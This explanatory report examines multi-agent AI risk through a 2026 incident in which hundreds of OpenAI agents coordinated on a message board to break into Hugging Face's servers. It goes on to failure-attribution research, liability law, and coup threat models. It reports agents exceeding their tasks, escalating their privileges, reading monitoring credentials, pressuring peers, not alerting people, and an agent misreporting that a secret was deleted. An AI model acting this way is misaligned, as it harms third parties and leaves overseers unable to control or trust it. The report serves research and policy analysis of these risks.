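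The agents also made up rules as they went along. These rules let an agent own a shared file, put a hold on changes to it, or veto another agent's plan, but they worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. After another agent accidentally impersonated a peer, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.

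Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, even if they taught the others something. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead.

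The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it extracted data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. About 700 agents took part altogether. They specialised in different parts of the work, which they called lanes, and several new coordinators assigned agents to them. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

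Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents were after

The two reports differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate answer. METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR's staff didn't check these labels closely, but both motives are very different from wanting power for its own sake.

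The agents still gathered a good deal of power. In the same sample, 66 showed a broader interest in passwords or shared computing resources. This is a problem for Drexler's argument that a bounded task gives an AI little reason to seize resources. Each agent had the narrow job of retrieving one string. But some had enough budget to work on it for days, and when the job turned out to be impossible, almost any new access looked as if it might help. Drexler's services also have limits on time and resources, and the attack suggests that those limits matter more than a narrow task.

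Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. More often, agents that had doubts went ahead anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a person or reporting the misbehaviour outside the group. It found between three and six, none of which did so.

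The group's contribution is hard to measure. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs, including the first way into Hugging Face, but the group gave them a reason to look, copied their discoveries within hours and supplied hundreds of agents to exploit them. The group could also learn things that no lone agent could. For instance, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer run, but some agents left behind programs that reported on the scorer to the others. METR concludes that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones, even if it had run for a very long time.

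METR is less sure whether the coordination helped. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to beat the scorer they imagined. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

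### How much of it OpenAI had trained

No one planned the attack, but OpenAI had trained some of the habits behind it. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI gives its models an official tool for talking to each other. It found that in rare cases during training, agents had improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and the training had rewarded them for it. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent wasn't meant to share, rose sharply.

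OpenAI also had warnings. A team noticed agents using a message board in May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the same cybersecurity benchmark and decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked the internal service offline, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. The company replaced the service, tightened its settings and restarted the tests on 7 July. It acknowledges that it could have acted sooner on some of these signs.

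Tests of single agents could therefore have revealed much of the behaviour behind the attack. They would have shown an agent that rarely stopped looking for a way around an impossible task. They would have been much less likely to show hundreds of agents dropping their work to follow one discovery, or an agent giving up its own chances to help the others, which both seem to be group behaviours.

Message boards of this kind have also appeared elsewhere. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, sharing test answers and ideas for getting around their restrictions. They used 3,700 names, though one agent can use several. If agents keep finding places to talk, developers can't assume that agents given separate tasks will work separately.

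OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is evidence about a distributed structure under a single owner, and very weak evidence about a market in which many owners' agents compete. OpenAI could switch off every agent involved, which is a supposed advantage of having a single owner, but it didn't do so in time because it didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. Stopping individual agents also didn't erase the material they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found some of it and used it to regain administrator control of the internal service.

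A single owner can also change every agent's instructions at once. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into infrastructure during the same benchmark, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. The experiments are preliminary and the company has an interest in the result, but they suggest that developers can prevent a lot of group misbehaviour by working on the agents one at a time. They don't show whether an agent would keep following its instructions after meeting a thousand peers that had abandoned theirs.

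### Small groups and peer pressure

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that shows what can go wrong with only a few agents. It used six, four running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, long-term memory, an email account and access to a chat server, and could rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

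The researchers describe eleven kinds of failure. In one, an agent called Ash was asked by a woman who was not its owner to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email setup with her approval. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. In another, an agent refused to give a stranger a social security number but forwarded the whole email containing it when the stranger asked for that instead.

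Either failure could have happened with a single agent. Shapira and colleagues also describe unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another, and agents that spread damaging claims about each other. After Ash posted about the deleted email on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing the password Ash had been trying to protect. But the agents also protected each other in one case, when they coordinated over suspicious requests and an attempt to get at their configuration files failed.

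The study was meant to show that such failures can happen, and it gives no estimate of how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weak evidence of how groups of agents behave on their own. In most of its best-documented failures, the agents couldn't tell whom to obey, and a single general system with an inbox could have the same weakness.

An agent can also defer to a group that doesn't exist. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure* summarises an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo ran 22,500 trials, telling a model that other named AI models had agreed on a wrong answer. Those other models were only names in the text. The model could work out the right answer in its reasoning and still submit the wrong one, and two imaginary peers were enough to cause this. Deference to a group is therefore partly a trait of the individual model. Developers can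 test for it with one agent and invented messages, and may be able to train it away before the agent meets a real group.

### What agents do on their own

Single agents have broken plenty of rules too. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that one agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, had found the hidden original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools couldn't do, so it gave itself administrator rights on its computer and changed the time that way. Training rewarded both behaviours, and this sort of probing became more common as one training run went on.

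These agents had no peers to encourage them, so group pressure can't explain their behaviour. They also did far less damage than the group that attacked Hugging Face. But they worked on two small tasks inside OpenAI's own systems, neither of which would have led an agent to attack another company. The task or the size of the budget could explain the difference in damage as easily as the number of agents could.

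The Hugging Face attack is one of many cases in which agents have gone out of bounds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things that their users didn't want. Anthropic's models and another OpenAI agent also entered real systems in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks.

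An incident attributed to one model belongs in the single-agent baseline only if the agent was working alone. One model can run as ten thousand agents, so naming the model responsible doesn't establish how many agents took part or whether they were in contact. A fair count would also have to account for how much work agents do alone and in groups. If lone agents do 95% of the work and cause 80% of the incidents, they are safer per unit of work than groups, even though they cause four times as many incidents.

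### No control group

The Hugging Face reports don't show how much the message board mattered, because METR's analysis covers only agents that used it. The figure of more than 90% is easy to misread because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 joined the board, most of which had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. The attackers therefore came from a small group that was in effect self-selected for persistence and willingness to break rules. No one has reported how many of these agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had never found each other.

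Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of attacking Hugging Face by itself. Even if the agents were completely isolated, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.99^1200, or more than 99.99%. But only about 12 agents would be expected to attack, each without the others' discoveries, instead of 700 working together. Contact between the agents would then have made the attack much larger but barely more likely. If each agent's chance were instead one in a million, there would almost certainly have been no attack without the board. The evidence so far is compatible with both possibilities.

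Anthropic gave 45 agents separate virtual computers, a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It compared them with the usual method, in which agents work in parallel without communicating. This is roughly the design needed to test whether interaction leads agents to break more rules, but Anthropic measured how many flaws the agents found, not how many rules they broke.

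Researchers could run a similar comparison in a simulated network, with some impossible tasks and some tempting targets that the instructions forbid. They would need at least four versions, each with the same total computing budget.

| Version | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| **One agent of a more capable model, matched to the group's ability and speed** | The risk from a single system that can do the same work |
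| **Many agents with no way to communicate** | The risk from running many copies |
| **Many agents with a shared message board** | The effect of real cooperation |
| **One agent with a board full of invented messages** | The effect of believing that others are breaking the rules |

The researchers would record how often each version attacked a forbidden target, how much damage it did and whether any agent alerted a person. They should repeat the test with models that haven't been trained to collaborate, since OpenAI's models had been.

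The first row matters most for choosing between one system and many, but the Hugging Face case provides the least evidence about it. A fair test would compare the 700 attackers with a single system as capable as all of them together, equally persistent and given the same impossible task. If that system attacked Hugging Face just as often, dividing it into agents would not have caused the danger. If it attacked less often, or asked a person for help, acting as a group would have caused much of what happened in July.

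## Tracing a failure and deciding who answers for it

After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, investigators have to find the cause, and then someone has to decide who is responsible. Finding the cause doesn't settle who is responsible, since a court may know every step of an accident and still face several companies that all followed the rules. A court may also hold a company liable for a faulty product without learning exactly how the fault arose.

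Researchers have found little sign that a single system's failures are easier to explain than those of many interacting agents, even though there is only one system to investigate. Several companies can also share responsibility for one model, so using a single system doesn't always settle who answers for a failure.

### Finding the agent and the step

Developers face a small version of the tracing problem whenever a team of agents gets an answer wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer questions using tools such as web browsers. For each run, three experts blamed the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that took that step.

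The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. For example, if an agent had failed to find a fact online, the expert had to visit the same websites to check whether the fact was there.

The researchers then gave the job to language models, mainly GPT-4o, in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or decide which half contained the mistake and keep halving until one step was left. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the right step only 8.7% of the time. Going step by step was the best way to find the step, with 14.2% accuracy, but it named the right agent only 32% of the time. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step, so even the best method barely beat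 chance at finding the step.

All three methods did worse on longer logs, and in logs of about 100 steps or more they almost never found the right step. The Hugging Face attack involved about 17,600 actions, according to Fortune (2026), and most of them achieved nothing.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on logs from the same dataset. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 new failures with fuller records. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026) propose specialised methods. The logs and methods differ, so the table is more useful for seeing the general trend than for ranking the studies.

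| Study | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues, best method for each** | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| **Chen and colleagues, full records** | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| **Zheng and colleagues, short logs** | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| **Zheng and colleagues, long logs** | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| ***Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*** | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| ***BLADE*** | 66.8% | 57.6% |

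How accurately a model can trace a failure depends on what the logs record as well as on the model. Zhang and colleagues' logs mostly showed what each agent wrote, while Chen and colleagues also recorded what each agent had been told. When Chen and colleagues removed this information and the description of the team, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step where it went wrong. They judged that in at least 21% of the older cases, no one could reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. This is a serious problem for an open market, where a company can see what a competitor's agent sent but not the instructions that agent was given.

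Models' internal states may also contain information about a failure that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of small open-weight models as they processed the logs. With one of these models, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best method of prompting the model. Better methods could therefore make tracing much easier, at least for anyone with access to the model's parameters.

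### Is one model's failure easier to explain?

Chen and colleagues studied three systems, one of which was a single agent that repairs software. They divided this agent into functions, such as planning and using tools, and asked which function had failed. The method that did best overall on fixed records identified the right function 64% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. For the other two systems, which were teams of agents, it identified the right agent about 67% of the time and the right step about 31% of the time. The single agent's failures were not much easier to diagnose, although the tasks were different and it supplied only 44 failures.

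When a fully monolithic system fails, investigators already know which agent was at fault, but that doesn't help anyone fix the problem. They still have to explain why the model acted as it did, and the answer may lie in its training. With a team of agents, they must first find the agent at fault and then answer the same question, though the team's messages can narrow the search. If an agent acted on a false figure, for example, the messages may show who supplied it, whereas a single model might have invented the figure without leaving any record.

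Identifying which agent failed is also less useful when all the agents are copies of the same model. Another copy in the same position would probably have done much the same thing, so the real cause may be the shared model, the instructions or how someone arranged the team.

Even the search for a cause involves some judgement about responsibility, because different rules can blame different agents for the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

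### How long it took to trace the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realized they might be investigating the same attack only when they compared this evidence.

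By then, as Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI already knew about the attack.

In the other case, a single OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI began a wide review of its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that the company's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching "billions" of runs.

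OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents involved** | About 700 | One |
| **Who noticed the attack first** | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| **Time from the attack's start until OpenAI linked it to its agents** | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
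| **Time until OpenAI contacted the victim about it** | Same day | At least 29 days |

The single agent took up to six times as long to trace as the 700, but the large attack was conspicuous enough for the victim to notice, while Australian agencies missed the small one. The difference in time therefore doesn't show that single agents are harder to trace. In each case, one owner also had access to all the agents' records. If the 700 agents had belonged to a hundred companies, each company might have had a small piece of the evidence and no idea who had the rest.

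A single owner can search its records quickly, but it can also decide what outsiders see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period included the attack but not the earlier warnings or the agents' return to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

Several companies can also be involved in one model's failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular. If one company builds a model and another builds the test environment, they can disagree about whether to blame a flaw in the environment or the model that exploited it, even when the system is a single agent.

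### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of dispute the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. One common answer is to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about it. Another is to blame the whole organisation, which can excuse every member.

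Thompson preferred to judge officials one by one. He asked whether each person's act or failure to act had contributed to the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He was sceptical of officials who said that someone else would have done the same if they had refused. An AI company could similarly try to excuse releasing a dangerous model by saying that its competitors were about to release theirs.

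Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, poor testing, and the lack of hardware that could have blocked an overdose all contributed. Nissenbaum argued that people also avoid responsibility by treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while refusing liability for it. She wanted clearer standards of care and strict liability, which would make producers pay for the harm their products cause even if they were not careless.

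We normally blame people only for things they could control and foresee. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and user may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no one will be responsible for the harm they cause.

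This gap can arise with one machine, one maker and one user, so keeping AI in a single system wouldn't close it. But a maker that can't predict what its machine will do usually knows this, and can still limit what the machine has access to or decide not to sell it. Not knowing which accident will happen is therefore a weak excuse for taking no precautions.

### Four companies and one water supply

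An invented example shows how responsibility can become hard to assign. A developer sells a language model that passes its safety tests, but warns in the documentation that the model occasionally accepts impossible data. A second company fine-tunes the model for industrial work, training it to ask fewer unnecessary questions. A water company, the operator, puts the model in charge of a team of agents that adjusts the chemicals in the water. The agents may change a dose by up to 5% at a time without approval. A fourth company provides the software that connects the agents to the sensors.

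One night, an acidity sensor goes offline. The software records a reading of 0, which is its documented behavior. On the pH scale, 0 means extremely acidic, so an agent raises the alkali dose by 5%. The next reading is also 0, so the agent raises the dose by another 5%. After 60 increases, the dose is almost 19 times its normal level (1.05^60), and the water seriously burns more than 50 people.

Each company has met its own standard, but they differ in what they could control and what they knew.

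| | How it contributed | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Its model accepted an impossible reading | The original training, and whether to sell the model | The model's weakness, but not how the water company would use it |
| **Fine-tuner** | Its training made the agent less likely to ask staff about the reading | The extra training and the tests that followed | That the agent would ask less often, but not that a sensor could report a false zero |
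| **Operator** | It allowed repeated changes without capping the total | The agents' permissions, and the switch that turns them off | Its own limits, but not how the agent or the sensor software would behave |
| **Tool provider** | Its software reported a broken sensor as 0 | The software and its manual | What the 0 meant, but not that an AI would act on it |

All four companies pass a test of causation, because the accident would not have happened if any one of them had acted differently. But none passes a strict test of control or knowledge, because each controlled only part of the process and knew too little to foresee the accident, even though together they had all the relevant information.

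The operator has the weakest excuse. It knew it had set no limit on the total change, and no other company could switch the agents off that night. It could have set a limit without predicting what would go wrong. A court could also decide that the other companies' standards were too low, since a company can meet its own standard without taking reasonable care.

Replacing the team of agents with one general model could still leave all four companies in the case. If one company had made and run everything, the victims would have a clear defendant, but four of its departments could have had the same gaps in their knowledge as the four companies did.

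The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to deal with this inside each model provider. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should help when a warning stays within one department, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for what happens between companies.

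### Making a company answer

Philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be responsible in its own right. They show that a group can reach a decision that doesn't follow from its members' separate judgements. For example, three directors agree to delay a product only if it has a serious flaw and outsiders could exploit that flaw.

| | Is the flaw serious? | Could outsiders exploit it? | Delay? |
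|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director reasons consistently, and a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a delay, but the board still decides against delaying. If the product then causes harm, blaming only the directors could miss a fault in how the company makes decisions. Making the company pay gives it a reason to change its procedures. This works poorly if the company has few assets, and senior staff may care little about a fine that shareholders pay. Corporate liability should therefore supplement individual responsibility rather than replace it.

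Criminal liability is harder to establish because many crimes require intent. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that after the Medicare break-in, Australia's prime minister announced an inquiry that would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government already knew that OpenAI ran the agent, but not whether it had committed a crime.

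Under joint and several liability, victims can recover the full amount from any one of the companies liable for the same harm, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. In the water case, the victims wouldn't have to prove what share of the burns each company caused. Companies would also have a reason to check their partners before working with them. But the richest company may have to pay for the mistakes of a bankrupt one. The rule also applies only to companies that are liable, so it wouldn't help the victims if a court found that all four had taken reasonable care.

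### The EU's new product rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive deals with part of this problem by making liability strict. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten countries had published drafts. Some drafts differed in ways that could matter, although the directive is supposed to create the same rules across the EU.

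The directive treats software as a product. People who are harmed need only show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company fails to comply. This gives companies a good reason to keep usable logs and reduces the advantage of being the only party that understands a complicated system.

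In the water case, the directive could apply to several of the companies. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. The fine-tuner might therefore be liable as a manufacturer, and the developer and the tool provider could be liable for defective parts. Companies liable for the same damage under the directive can be jointly and severally liable. Other laws would probably decide the water company's liability for how it used the agents.

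The directive would have done little for Hugging Face even if it had already applied, because only individuals, not companies, can make claims under it. The model that did most of the damage was also an internal one that OpenAI never sold. Jahangir (2026) says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent agent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product reaches the market.

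The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with the strict liability a company will have for injuries if it sells an agent under its own brand. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. This could leave victims with no one to sue if the harm came from a free model a hobbyist had retrained.

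Emergent behaviour could create another gap. Companies can generally avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict this defence. If a hundred agents pass every known test and do harm only when they interact, each maker might argue that its agent had no defect that anyone could have found.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some claims outside product law, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). By October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software and AI, but its consultation runs until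 January 2027 and it doesn't expect to publish a final report until late that year.

### Identities, logs and insurance

Courts can apply these rules only if they can connect an agent's action to someone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, an unreviewed working paper from a foundation that promotes a blockchain for agents, proposes giving every agent a verifiable identity. Secure hardware would sign a record of each agent's actions, which agents could add to but not change. This would make it easier to tell which agent sent a message and whether anyone later altered the record.

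A signature doesn't show that a message is true or explain why an agent sent it. An agent can honestly sign a false statement, and someone who steals an agent's key can sign in its name. An identity also has to lead to a person or company that can pay. If agents were registered to a company with no assets, victims could easily identify them but would recover almost nothing by suing the company.

The records also have to be stored where the agents can't access them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. According to Satter and colleagues, monitoring systems were already disconnected in some earlier tests. A separate company could keep the logs, but complete records of what agents wrote and were told would contain trade secrets and private information. Agents' owners might agree to store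 such records and release them only after an accident.

Insurance can help when a responsible company is too small to pay. A company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, whether its agents cause $20 million or $2 billion of damage, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Spreading control among many small owners makes this problem worse. If the law required them to buy insurance, victims would have another source of compensation, and insurers could charge more for agents without good logs or spending limits.

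Insurers would struggle if the agents shared a flaw. Consider an insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.1% chance a year of causing $100 million of damage. It should expect to pay $100 million a year on average. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is about 0.06%. If all the companies use one model and fail together, there is a 0.1% chance each year that the insurer will owe $100 billion. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive that year. An insurer could limit how many customers it covers that rely on the same model, which would give those customers a financial reason to use different ones.

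## Does spreading AI out keep power spread out?

An insurer that covers a thousand companies using one AI model has to worry that a single flaw will hurt them all. The same dependence gives power over all thousand companies to the model's developer, who can raise prices, change how the model behaves or refuse to serve a customer. Supporters of distributed AI often hope that many systems will stop any one person or company from becoming too powerful. Whether they do depends on who controls the systems and what the systems need to run.

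### A million agents and one owner

A company that runs a million agents on its own servers has a very distributed system, but all the control is in one place. It may even have more control than the head of a human organisation of the same size, who has to persuade employees to stay and can't stop them from refusing an order or talking to a journalist. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one base model, which reduces conflict between them, and that one coordinating agent could deal with all the others directly. The company would then save money on layers of managers, but it would also lose people who could object.

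Owners don't have perfect control over their agents, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the public doesn't gain control of agents that escape their owner.

Having many owners of AI agents keeps power spread out only if they can act without permission from the same few companies. A small law firm might own an agent that uses one company's model and runs in another company's data centre, and either company could shut the agent down. Since nearly all leading agent products use three families of models, a market with thousands of agent owners could depend on three developers.

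Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each company's share of a market and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. For a market with 10,000 equal owners of AI agents, the result is 10,000. If those agents run on three models with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, measuring the same market by model gives only 1 / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 2.6.

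Computing power is concentrated too. By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's summary of a Financial Times report, puts the quarter's spending at $207 billion, most of it on chips and data centres.

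Few other companies could spend this much. Even Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of minus $45.2 billion in that quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua. The four companies are fairly evenly matched, though. By the economists' measure, their planned spending is as concentrated as if it were split equally among 3.9 companies. They also have competitors, including companies in China and SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion this year. So a small group of companies owns the computing power, and none of the four is far ahead of the others.

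Open-weight models give people more independence because no developer can take them back, and Epoch AI estimates that the best ones are only about four months behind the best closed models. But people with the same model can have very different amounts of power, depending on how many copies they can run. If 100,000 people each run one copy and a company runs a million, the company has ten times as much AI labour as all of them combined. Publishing a model therefore does less to limit a company that owns most of the chips than one whose only advantage is the model.

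Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how market power could turn into political power. Governments want growth and fear foreign rivals, so they give AI companies lighter rules. This helps the companies take over other industries, such as energy and logistics. Security agencies then become their partners, because the technology matters so much for defence. Eventually, an AI company could punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to essential software.

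Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but very bad, and acknowledges that it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. A four-month lag is some evidence against this outcome, as long as competitors can also get enough chips. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that elites will stop supporting democracy once they no longer need workers or soldiers, which could happen even with a hundred competing AI companies.

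### What a coup no longer needs

People who want to seize a government have always needed help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep the state running, and the rest of the army has to stay out of the way. Any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection and allow a very small group or a single person to take power, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this might happen.

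The first begins with a head of state or a general who already has legitimate authority. The armed forces replace people with AI because it is faster and cheaper, and they build it to obey the chain of command. At first this looks like ordinary modernisation. Once AI does enough of the work, the leader gives an illegal order, such as to arrest members of parliament, and there is no longer anyone whose refusal could stop it.

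In the second, someone at an AI company trains a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model behaves normally in tests, so the government buys it and gives it important jobs. If the company uses its models to build their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. The plotter needs few accomplices, and the models might control military robots by the time they act.

The third way, which requires no hidden loyalty, is for a few senior people in a company or government to keep the most capable AI for themselves. They use it to plan strategy, persuade people, break into computers and design weapons better than anyone else can. They might gain power gradually and mostly legally until they were strong enough to seize the rest.

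Having several independent AI developers helps much more against some of these plots than others.

| Who plots | What the plotter needs | Would several developers help? |
|---|---|---|
| **A leader who replaces people with obedient AI** | AI that follows illegal orders | Not much, if every developer's AI obeys the same leader |
| **A developer who hides a loyalty in a model** | Wide use of that model, and tests that miss the loyalty | Yes, because rivals can test the model and supply alternatives |
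| **Insiders who keep the best AI for themselves** | A large lead over everyone else | Yes, while rivals stay close behind |

Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's drones. A plotter at one of them would control a quarter of the drones and might have to fight the rest. But if all four companies used the same compromised model, the plotter could control every drone. This is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy critical systems from several independent providers. They also want developers to share their most advanced systems with several groups of people, so that no small group has them to itself.

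Preventing a coup by a legitimate leader requires a different defence. Developers could train AI to refuse orders that break the law, and lawmakers could require approval from a court or a second official before AI uses force. These limits could be present or missing whether there is one general system or a hundred. For this kind of coup, the number of people who must approve an order matters more than the number of companies that supply the AI.

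Rival holders can check each other. Their experts can recognise suspicious behaviour in a competitor's model, their systems can defend against an attack, and their products give people an alternative if one company tries to cut them off. But a rival may not know about a plot, or may prefer sharing the gains to fighting. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple AIs divided the humans' property instead of protecting it, and two human owners could do the same.

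Four months is a short time to organise a coup with today's AI, but it might be long enough if AI were improving much faster. The balance between rivals in 2026 is therefore only moderate evidence that they could still restrain each other later.

### One project for the whole world

Others think several competing projects are more dangerous than one. Each competitor has a reason to hurry, and a pause is easier to arrange when one organisation can decide on it alone. A single project could also be more secure, because a thief who wants an advanced model can choose the most poorly defended of several projects. If five projects each independently have a 10% chance of having their model stolen, there is a 41% chance that at least one model is stolen.

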